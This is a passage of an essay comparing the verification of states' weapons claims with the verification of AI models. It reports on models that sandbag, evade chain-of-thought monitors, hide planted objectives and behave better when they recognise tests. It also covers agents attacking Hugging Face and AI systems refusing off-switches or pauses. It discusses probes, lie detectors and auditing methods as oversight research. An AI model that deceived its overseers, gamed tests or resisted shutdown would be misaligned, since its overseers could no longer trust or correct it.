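Iraq had to prove that it did not have weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required it to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to destroy them under supervision. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons, without inspectors or proper records, to hide how much it had owned. Its 2002 claim that it had no such weapons left was essentially true, but it couldn't document what had happened to them. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

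Some analysts think Saddam Hussein was bluffing, encouraging doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on a problem that a government creates for itself by cheating. If it admits the cheating to clear its name, it also proves that its earlier declarations were false. Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of documents, and inspectors concluded that it had been deceiving them for four years. In her account, Saddam also had less control over his officials than outsiders assumed. Some kept hiding things after he had decided to cooperate, because they feared punishment for whatever came to light, and foreign governments took this for official policy.

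The Americans misinterpreted even a genuine intercept. Shortly before the war they recorded an Iraqi officer telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, played the recording to the UN Security Council as evidence of concealment. American military researchers later concluded from captured Iraqi records that the officers had been trying to comply with the UN's demands. The Americans had the words right, as they had with Tokyo's messages in 1921, but this time they misunderstood the purpose.

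An empty search should not reassure inspectors much unless it would probably have found any hidden weapons. If inspectors start out 80 percent sure that a government has hidden weapons, and a search would find them 60 percent of the time, then finding nothing should lower their suspicion to 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2), or about 62 percent. If they think the government moves its weapons before they arrive, so that a search would succeed only 10 percent of the time, their suspicion should fall only to 78 percent. An empty search therefore does little to reduce suspicion of a government with a record of cheating.

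Each case has a rough counterpart in AI. Tokyo's telegrams resemble the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Data centres, like missile sites, are large and immobile, so outsiders can count them from above. The count shows how much computing power a company has, but not what its models can do. Showing that a model has no hidden ability or aim is like showing that Iraq had no hidden weapons, because both require proving an absence.

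### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Like a telegram to a delegate, this writing is most informative when the model needs it to do its work. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that current models are much less capable when they can't write their thoughts down, and that the most sophisticated deception they knew of relied on written reasoning (*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, 2025). They expect more capable models to need the writing less, and perhaps to realize that they should leave some things out of it.

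In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and could sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

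These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show its ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

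The fall in flags is hard to interpret because monitorability fell too. If the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less there would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. For example, if a monitor caught 80 of one model's 100 offences and 40 of the next model's 100, the flags would halve while the number of offences stayed the same. In a note added on 9 September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

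Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run calculations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says its findings show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Most of these methods require access to the model's weights.

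### What access to the weights allows

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which it recalculates at each of its many layers. Someone who has the weights can record these activations and look for patterns in them. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Let d be the average of the activations over answers known to be deceptive, and h the average over honest ones. The probe scores a new set of activations, z, by how far it lies in the direction from h to d:

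score = z · (d − h) / |d − h|.

Suppose a toy model has two activations, and that lies average (3, 1) and honest answers average (1, 1). The direction from the honest average to the lying average is (1, 0), so the probe ignores the second number. An answer with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2.8, close to the lies' average of 3, so it looks like a lie. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, and some probes use more complex statistics, but the principle is the same. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can often recognise, such as a topic.

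The developer can also steer the model by altering its activations while it runs. If the developer has found a direction associated with honesty, it can push the activations that way and see whether the answers change. Finally, it can briefly retrain the model on correct answers to a test. If the score rises much more than so little training could explain, the model probably had the ability already.

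### Searching for a planted aim

To find out how much this access helps, researchers have trained models to conceal things and asked other people to find them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in AI training would reward, even if this exploited the graders' mistakes, and then trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim investigated the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

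The weights came with the data, so the exercise doesn't show which made the difference. The data included documents that the researchers had written about the graders' mistakes to plant the aim. A team investigating an aim that arose by accident might have no such clue.

A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), compares the tools more directly. It covers 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess produced 56 models. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and after each investigation it could make ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

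With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often produced false confessions that wasted the investigator's time.

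In some failures, as in Powell's, the evidence was real but the investigator misread it. One model's secret was that it cheated on programming tests. The sparse autoencoder turned up features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same tools, so these figures may understate what access to the weights can achieve.

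### Searching for hidden ability

Feigned weakness is harder for an investigator to notice than an odd habit, because a low score may be accurate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. One team prepared five models. Three were honest, and two had learned to perform like a weaker model unless the input contained a kind of password, which let the researchers confirm that they still had the ability. The auditors had 160 working hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes.

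The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. The only model they said they were confident in deploying was a sandbagger. They put the chance that each honest model was sandbagging at over 90 percent, though they may have exaggerated because the rules rewarded confidence. One of the honest models was a small, weak model that the organisers had padded to look bigger. The auditors distrusted it because they expected more from a model of its apparent size, and, like Iraq, it had no way to show that it had nothing to hide.

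The probes had correctly flagged the sandbagger that the auditors trusted. The auditors understandably gave this result little weight, because harmless quirks of wording also set off the probes. They could see these false alarms but had no reliable way to correct for them.

In a second round, the auditors had 80 more hours and could retrain the models. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct answer and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one of the honest models. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking exercises, and they ran out of time to retrain it on those. They finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

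When the researchers retrained the model after the contest, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. The training evidently taught the model something new as well as uncovering what it was hiding. Honest models also improved with retraining, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. An improvement after retraining is therefore only moderate evidence that a model was sandbagging.

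A developer may be able to find out how dangerous a model is without settling whether it was sandbagging. Retraining drew out the full ability of both sandbagging models, so Taylor and colleagues recommend it as a precaution whether or not anyone suspects the model. No government can do anything similar to a rival's army. The method requires correct answers to train on, which may be hard to get for tasks that no person or other model can do. A model that sandbags for reasons of its own might also resist retraining better than one that responds to a password. Two models are too few to show how often the method would fail.

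### Why lie detectors are hard to trust

A reliable lie detector would be more direct, because a developer could ask a model whether it was sandbagging and check the answer. In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports an error in how the published code set the alarm threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

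False alarms matter a lot when most answers are honest. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when its threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral steps, but only 18.9 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent.

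Suppose a detector had those last two rates for individual answers, and one answer in 1,000 was deceptive. In a million answers, it would catch 189 deceptive answers, miss 811 and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. The detection rate is also far below the 90 percent needed to make hiding a losing choice in the example from Mohseni's game.

Probes often learn to detect something that accompanies lying in their training examples rather than lying itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that nearly perfect probes failed when the writing style changed, although training them on varied styles restored most of their accuracy. Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) improved the AUROC by 0.032 with a single general probe, and estimated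 that matching the probe to the kind of deception, which requires knowing what kind to expect, could improve it by 0.108.

The most important lie in feigned weakness is "I do not know." *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, though earlier tests had shown that it did know. A rule that flagged every denial of knowledge would have separated these lies from honest answers quite well, with an AUROC of 0.916, but it would also have flagged every truthful denial.

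To rule out this shortcut, they compared 78 lies by the model Llama 3.3 70B with 112 identically worded honest denials. Probes built by having the model play honest and deceptive characters did no better than probes pointing in random directions. Another probe was built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, such as those about unrecorded private details. It could tell lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, and barely on a third. This is progress on the problem inspectors faced in Iraq, whose false denials and later true ones also sounded alike. But when Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on a wider range of lies, none caught half of them on any model at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

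Lies that a model has learned in training are particularly hard to catch. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on secret information while denying that they had it. One model treated its user as a woman, using feminine word endings when it translated her sentences into French, but told her it had no information about her gender. The researchers scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors had typical scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

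A fourth detector, a separate AI model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on models trained to lie. Comparing this score with the other detectors' scores is unfair because the researchers had kept only the cases where the secret was visible in the reasoning. More encouragingly, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. So far, this trend has been shown only for lies that researchers told the models to tell.

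Researchers can't test a deception detector without answers they know to be deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't yet have suitable examples. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model playing a secret agent may know that it is writing fiction. Even a model's false statement about itself may be sincere. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise, and concluded that the instruction had probably changed its beliefs.

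Cooney and colleagues also argue that to show a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have some way to detect the lie. They can therefore test their detectors only on lies that can already be caught by other means, which may not include the lies that matter most.

### Does holding the weights end private information?

Yardley's office had copies of Tokyo's telegrams before it could read them. Similarly, a developer has all of a model's weights but understands only some of what they do. Codebreakers know they have succeeded when gibberish turns into sentences. A probe, however, turns activations into a score, and the score alone does not show whether it measures lying, a style of writing or the words "I do not know."

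By the test for analogies, readable weights weaken the lesson about private information but don't defeat it. The lesson depends on one side knowing something that the other can't check, and a developer can check some of a model's statements about itself. Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors could already add useful evidence to an investigation. They think current methods are far from supporting a claim such as "we are 95 percent sure that this model does not have this aim." A negotiator deciding whether to call a bluff would want something closer to that level of confidence.

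The developer might know more about the model, in some respects, than the model does. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many of these experiments, has a limited ability to report on itself. Retraining might reveal a skill that the model didn't know it had and so couldn't have been hiding.

The experiments don't show how well inspection would work on a model that developed a hidden aim without anyone planting it, and there is no confirmed natural case to compare with the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because brief extra training changes a small and recognisable part of the model. Taylor and colleagues suggest they may be harder to find, because the sandbagging models in their study learned directly to underperform and had no need to reason about it, whereas a model that chose to sandbag might write down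 its reasons.

Outsiders also depend on the developer. Someone who can only converse with a model has the same access as the team that failed in Marks's exercise. Inspectors who receive the weights still have to trust that the company actually uses them. Since a company wants its product to look safe, outsiders have to consider that either the model or its developer might mislead them. OpenAI's statement about Astra is fairly believable because the company had little reason to invent unwelcome news. But an honest admission on one subject is weak evidence that a company has left nothing else out.

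### When an AI system would open itself to inspection

AI systems might sometimes have reason to make themselves understood. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks whether advanced systems that bargain with each other could avoid conflict by proving facts about themselves. A system could let the other side examine a copy of it until satisfied, an option Japan did not have with the Americans because a cabinet can't be copied.

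Staying silent about strength can be hard when proof is possible. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of system, with a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of winning a conflict, and each can prove which kind it is. A rival who receives no proof will at first assume the average, 50 percent. The 60 and 80 percent systems therefore prove their strength to get better terms. Silence then suggests an average chance of only 30 percent, so the 40 percent system proves its strength too. Only the weakest system has no reason to offer proof, and the rival can infer its 20 percent chance from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

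Unravelling can fail if proving one's strength would reveal too much. In Clifton's example, a country's strength depends partly on a secret technology, and a rival that learned about it could use that knowledge against the country, as the Soviets could have countered CANOPY WING. Inspection by copies could help. Each side would let a copy of the other examine it in isolation and send back only what they need to reach a deal, such as the odds of victory. Alternatively, a system could disclose everything on condition that its rival has committed not to exploit the information. Clifton argues that if both sides can make conditional disclosures and commitments of this kind, an outcome without wasteful conflict is always available to them.

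If they fought anyway over private information, the likely reason would be that they couldn't manage the disclosure. Clifton suggests three ways this could happen:

- Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they are able to examine another system's workings.
- Designing a more transparent successor might take so long that a rival would get ahead in the meantime.
- A very complex system's willingness to fight might be impossible to establish without expensive simulations of what it would do.

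The work on lie detectors supports the first of these concerns. If researchers who hold a model's weights can't confirm that it is telling the truth, handing over the weights can't prove its honesty. Clifton also warns that a partial improvement could make matters worse. For example, systems that became somewhat better at making believable commitments might commit to carrying out more threats.

Unravelling also assumes that everyone wants to look strong. If systems want to look weak, unravelling would have to run in reverse, with the 20 percent system proving its weakness first. But weakness is much harder to prove. A system can demonstrate an ability by using it, while a poor performance proves little because a stronger system could have performed just as poorly. Weak systems therefore have no easy way to distinguish themselves from strong ones that are hiding their abilities, and a strong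 system can stay silent without revealing that it is strong.

Humans who hold a model's weights can inspect it without its permission, but a willing model could still save them a lot of work. A model that was sandbagging could tell its developer what conditions would bring out its full ability. The developer could check this confession without a lie detector by trying those conditions and seeing whether the score rose. The model might still decline to confess for the reason Salib gave, that a confession invites the developer to change or withdraw it.

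## Testing copies in advance, and crises faster than human decisions

Before a confrontation, governments study their rivals and sometimes play war games in which their own officers act as the enemy. In 1962 President Kennedy could ask his advisers how Khrushchev would react to a blockade, but he couldn't test Khrushchev's reaction in advance. A developer can come close to doing this with an AI system by running the model through a simulated crisis hundreds of times, with the same weights it would have in a real one, and counting how often it misrepresents itself.

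### Rehearsing with the real opponent

In a simulation, the testers can make up the model's private information, so they can detect a lie just by comparing the model's answer with what they told it. They might tell the model that it could keep running for three days without outside power, and then have a negotiator ask how long it could last. If the model answers "three weeks", it is bluffing, and if it answers "a few hours", it is feigning weakness.

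The arithmetic is the same as for leaks, with runs in place of people. If the model misrepresents itself in 1 percent of runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 300 runs is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent. If it does so in one run in a thousand, the testers need about 3,000 runs for the same chance of catching it.

Testers can learn a lot from a single lie by rerunning the conversation and changing one detail at a time. If the model lies only when a deadline is close, negotiators can avoid setting deadlines. Historians still argue about whether an earlier British warning would have restrained Germany in July 1914, but testers could run a simulated crisis with and without such a warning.

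Rehearsal could even continue during a real crisis. If the developer had enough computers, it could make 300 copies of the model, including the conversation so far, and send them different replies to see how they responded. This would take about as long as testing one reply.

The results of testing a copy may not hold for a later version of the model, or for the same version if it has learned something important since the test.

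### When the model knows it is a test

Suppose the model misrepresents itself in 1 percent of the situations it believes are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it does so in only 0.1 percent of all tests. The chance of catching it in 300 runs then falls from 95 percent to 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 percent. Getting back to 95 percent would take about 3,000 runs, or about 30,000 if the model recognised 99 tests in 100, and would be impossible if it recognised every test.

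A model's ability to recognise tests also makes a clean record weaker evidence of honesty. If the model never recognised a test, 300 runs without a lie would be good evidence that it lies less than 1 percent of the time, but if it recognises nine tests in ten, the same record is compatible with a rate of up to 10 percent in real situations.

These figures treat the runs as independent, but runs of a single scenario may be no more independent than copies deciding whether to report. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the model always recognises a particular scenario and a 10 percent chance that it never does. Running that scenario 300 times has only a 9.5 percent chance of catching a lie, and more runs can't raise this above 10 percent. Testers would do better to run 300 different scenarios once each.

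### How often models recognise tests

AI models' written reasoning often mentions that they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI published that November. They compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and in 5 to 24 percent of real ones. The models were clearly better than chance at telling the two apart, but they also mistook a fair amount of real work for a test.

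Counting these remarks probably misses some cases in which a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose weights are public. Each had a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to the test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test. As with the lie detectors, though, the pattern may reflect some other difference between the two kinds of text.

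Models are also recognising tests more often. OpenAI finds that recognition increases with each generation of its models, because more capable ones are better at noticing invented data and inconsistent replies from software tools. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. A scenario that fooled one model may not fool its successor, so testers can't keep using an old estimate of how many tests a model recognises. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for updating such estimates, which measures both how reliably a model recognises tests and how easy each test is to recognise.

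### Whether recognition changes what models do

The arithmetic also holds only if models behave differently once they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety-testing document published with the model in September 2025, describes one of the most detailed experiments on this. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented situations in which it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never did anything wrong, but more than 80 percent of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

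The researchers then chose 14 patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed related to tests or fiction, and suppressed them one at a time. Each suppression made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9 percent of the situations. When the researchers suppressed ten patterns chosen at random, the model still did nothing wrong, so the misbehaviour probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

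Most of the 14 suppressions produced misbehaviour rates between 0 and 5 percent, so the highest figure overstates the usual effect. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in a second set of tests, about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a third, about financial crime. Even in the worst case, the model misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the original situations with nothing suppressed.

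Anthropic points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing this recognition made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, but did not make it pursue harmful goals of its own. Tests would make the model look better behaved than it is elsewhere even if they only reminded it of its principles. But a model that only needs a reminder isn't hiding an aim, so the experiment is weak evidence for the kind of deception that bargaining theory describes.

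Evidence from other models is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that added or removed reasoning about being tested. In the Apollo–OpenAI study, such changes affected how often models acted covertly, but Knecht and colleagues, who used models with public weights, found at most a small effect on answers. Anthropic reports that its later model Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

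An informal experiment in November 2026 found a larger effect in Anthropic's newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, which it took 34 percent of the time. Adding one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

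If the rates for Fable 5.2 held more widely, a model would cheat 7 percent of the time when it recognised a test and 34 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognised nine in ten tests, it would cheat on about 10 percent of them (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34), compared with 34 percent of the time outside testing. The real gap could be wider, because Fable 5.2 may have recognised some of the tests even without the added line.

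Hsu and Arnesen's study found a gap in the other direction. All six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Performance depended on what the models thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61 percent of the time. Others thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, which gave them a reason to ignore the warnings, and they succeeded only 23 percent of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

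A simulated crisis could go wrong in the same way. A model that thought the testers were checking its honesty might tell the truth, while one that thought they were checking how well it negotiates might bluff. Neither response would show what the model would do if it had something to lose. Testers therefore need to know both how often the model recognises tests and whether it then behaves differently. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

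Anthropic has begun to report how often recognizing a test affects a model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses its figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of them. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. But as cheema complains, Anthropic doesn't estimate whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can use the 43 percent to correct the test results.

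Some testers have decided they can't correct for models noticing that they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

### States that know when they are watched

Governments also behave differently when they know someone is watching. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India held off. In 1998 Indian engineers worked mostly at night, when the satellites could photograph little, and put their equipment back in its usual place by morning. India exploded five devices that May, surprising American intelligence.

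India had to work at the real site, so the satellites were at least pointed at the right place. Its engineers also had to work at night, in slow and awkward conditions, to keep the secret. A simulated crisis, by contrast, is separate from the real one, so a model can be honest in the simulation without giving up anything in the real crisis. The model also has no burden comparable to working at night, unless recognising tests takes up effort it needs for other things.

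Weapons inspectors try to arrive unannounced so that the other side has no time to hide evidence. The equivalent for AI is to make tests hard to distinguish from real use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has based some test scenarios on records of real work inside the company. If a developer copied a model during a real negotiation and tested the copy, the test could be even more convincing, because everything the model had read up to that point would be genuine.

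A test can be useful even if the model suspects it is a test. Suppose a model gains 10 from a successful lie in a real crisis and loses 100 if it is caught lying in a test. Lying is the better choice only if the model is more than 91 percent sure (100/110) that the crisis is real. A model that saw a 20 percent chance of a test would therefore tell the truth even in a real crisis. This works only if the model cares about the penalty and expects the testers to notice the lie.

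Doubt can also make a real crisis more dangerous. A model that mistook the crisis for an exercise might make threats, or even carry them out, without thinking anyone could get hurt. OpenAI's models already mention tests in 5 to 24 percent of the real work studied, so this mistake would not be unusual.

Developers can avoid this problem by observing models in ordinary use, but ordinary use includes few crises. A company may have millions of records of its model writing software and none of it negotiating under threat, so it still has to rely on simulations to test how the model would behave in a crisis.

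### Two weeks in 1962 and ten days in 2026

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and Kennedy learned about them on the morning of the 16th. Many of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the sites. The group debated in secret for most of a week before he chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that if he and his advisers had had to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably have chosen less prudently.

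Having time to decide helped again on 27 October, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb the anti-aircraft site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait. An immediate attack would have punished the Soviet government for something it hadn't ordered, and might have killed Soviet soldiers the day before the crisis ended.

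Slow messages, however, made the crisis worse. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The next morning, before Washington had replied, Moscow broadcast a second letter that demanded more, and the Americans had to guess which letter represented Soviet policy. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link to communicate faster, but they still wanted time to decide how to respond.

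The agents' attack on Hugging Face was much shorter, lasting from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after it ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible. In 1962 the Americans knew whose missiles they were looking at within two days of taking the photographs. If the agents had been making demands, nobody would have known whom to negotiate with until the attack was over.

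The agents exchanged an average of about ten messages and files a minute for five days. A person who read one a minute without stopping would need seven weeks to read them all. Even if Hugging Face or OpenAI had found the messages on the first day, people could not have kept up with them unaided.

The dates don't show that speed was the only problem. Investigators often take longer than a week to trace attacks by human hackers, and OpenAI was not expecting an attack from its own evaluation. Hugging Face shut out the remaining attackers before anyone had publicly identified them. A victim can often block an attack without knowing who is behind it, but it needs to know that to negotiate with the attacker or work out the attacker's aims.

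### Which remedies for misperception need time

Goldstein suggests that AI systems might make decisions within nanoseconds. Today's language models are much slower, and often spend minutes on a difficult problem. But even a crisis that lasted an hour would be too fast for people to do most of what Kennedy did.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans had time to check their intelligence. After the first photographs, they sent more U-2s over Cuba, and later low-flying aircraft, to find out how many missiles there were and how soon they would be ready. In a shorter crisis, a government might have to choose between acting on the first report and risking an attack while it checks.

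Suppose a warning that an AI system is attacking is as likely to be false as true. Permanently destroying the system would stop a real attack but would do 50 units of harm if the warning was false. A successful attack would do 100 units of harm. Destroying the system at once therefore has an expected harm of 0.5 × 50 = 25. If s is the chance that a real attack would succeed before people finished checking the warning, waiting has an expected harm of 0.5 × s × 100 = 50s. Waiting is better only if s is below one half. A faster attacker raises s, so a sensible government would strike on evidence that it would otherwise have checked first.

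Many costly signals also take time. In the earlier example of audience costs, a leader who backed down lost 5 for every week the confrontation had lasted. After an hour, he would lose only about 0.03, so his threat would be hardly more believable than cheap talk. The blockade of Cuba took days to organise, and gave Khrushchev time to see that Kennedy was serious and to order ships to turn back.

Some signals require a sacrifice that an AI system could make immediately, such as giving up money or computing time it owned. But a person would still have to notice the sacrifice, confirm that the system had really lost something and persuade colleagues that this mattered. If that took a day, the signal would be useless in a crisis that lasted an hour.

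The two sides would consult at more unequal speeds than Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both had to gather their advisers and wait for them to finish arguing. A group of AI copies could exchange views in minutes, while the people on the other side were still trying to reach a minister by telephone. The copies might then interpret the delay as a refusal, or as a sign that the humans were preparing to attack. Humans could reduce this danger by telling the system in advance how long their decisions usually take.

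A cooling-off period would help the humans more than the AI. People under pressure get angry and tired, and may think more clearly after a night's sleep. There is no good reason to expect a delay to help a model unless new information arrives in the meantime or the model uses the time for further reasoning.

By the test for analogies, the lesson that leaders should slow a crisis down applies only if both sides have to wait, or if one side can make the other wait. In 1962, neither superpower could attack without a serious risk of nuclear retaliation, so both had a reason to hold back. An AI system that could finish its attack before people reacted would not have that reason.

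### Pausing, slowing and restarting a model

People can gain time by pausing an AI system, an option Kennedy did not have. In the example of the uncertain warning, suppose a pause loses 5 in work and stops a real attack while people check. The government then has a third option besides destroying the system, with a loss of 25, and waiting, with an expected loss of 50s. Pausing is better than destroying the system, and better than waiting whenever s is above 10 percent. Even if the pause sometimes fails and lets a real attack succeed, it is still better than destroying the system as long as it fails less than 40 percent of the time.

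That depends on the system running only on computers that people control, with no copies elsewhere that could carry on. Someone with the authority to pause it must also realise that something is wrong, which in July 2026 did not happen until the damage was done. And people must be able to manage without the system, which a hospital that relies on it might not be able to do.

A pause is also less useful if humans need the system's consent. Goldstein argues that compromise over an off-switch is unusually hard because an AI that accepts one immediately becomes less powerful. A system strong enough to refuse would have good reason to do so, and pausing is therefore most dependable with systems weaker than the ones he has in mind. Developers who want to be able to pause a system have to preserve that ability before they need it.

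Building delays into a system in advance avoids the need to notice trouble in time. A developer could let a model draft plans at full speed but hold large payments or changes to a power grid for a day, pending human approval. But if two governments use AI systems against each other, the one that insists on a day's delay may lose to the one that doesn't, so both may drop the delay unless each can check that the other has kept it.

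Restarting a model has no counterpart in the history of diplomacy. Kennedy could not make Khrushchev forget something he had learned, but if a negotiator accidentally tells a model the worst deal that humans would accept, the developer can go back to a copy saved before the mistake. But a restart affects only the model, so it can't retract a message the model has already sent or repair a computer it has already broken into.

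## Large and fast-growing differences in power

Governments usually have a rough idea of how strong their rivals are. In 1939 Stalin misjudged how hard Finland would fight, but he had no reason to fear that the Finnish army would take Moscow. In a conflict with an advanced AI system, people might be unable to rule out either a quick victory or a quick defeat. The system's strength could also change a great deal within months. Uncertainty about its strength and rapid change in that strength would give an AI system different reasons to misrepresent itself.

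### A safe offer or a low one

Suppose humans and an AI system are dividing something worth 1. Humans make one offer, and if the AI refuses it, the two sides fight. The AI knows whether it is weak or strong, but humans don't. A weak AI would win with probability w, and a strong one with probability w + Δ. Fighting reduces the humans' payoff by h and the AI's by a.

A weak AI accepts any share of at least w − a, because that is what war is worth to it. A strong AI accepts only a share of at least w + Δ − a. Humans therefore have two sensible choices, a safe offer that both kinds accept or a low offer that only a weak AI accepts.

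If the AI is weak, the low offer saves humans Δ. If it is strong, the low offer leads to war, and humans get 1 − w − Δ − h instead of the 1 − w − Δ + a they would have kept by making the safe offer. They lose h + a, the war costs of both sides, which we can call C. The AI's cost counts because the safe offer let humans keep what the AI would have given up to avoid fighting. If q is the probability that the AI is weak, the low offer is better when

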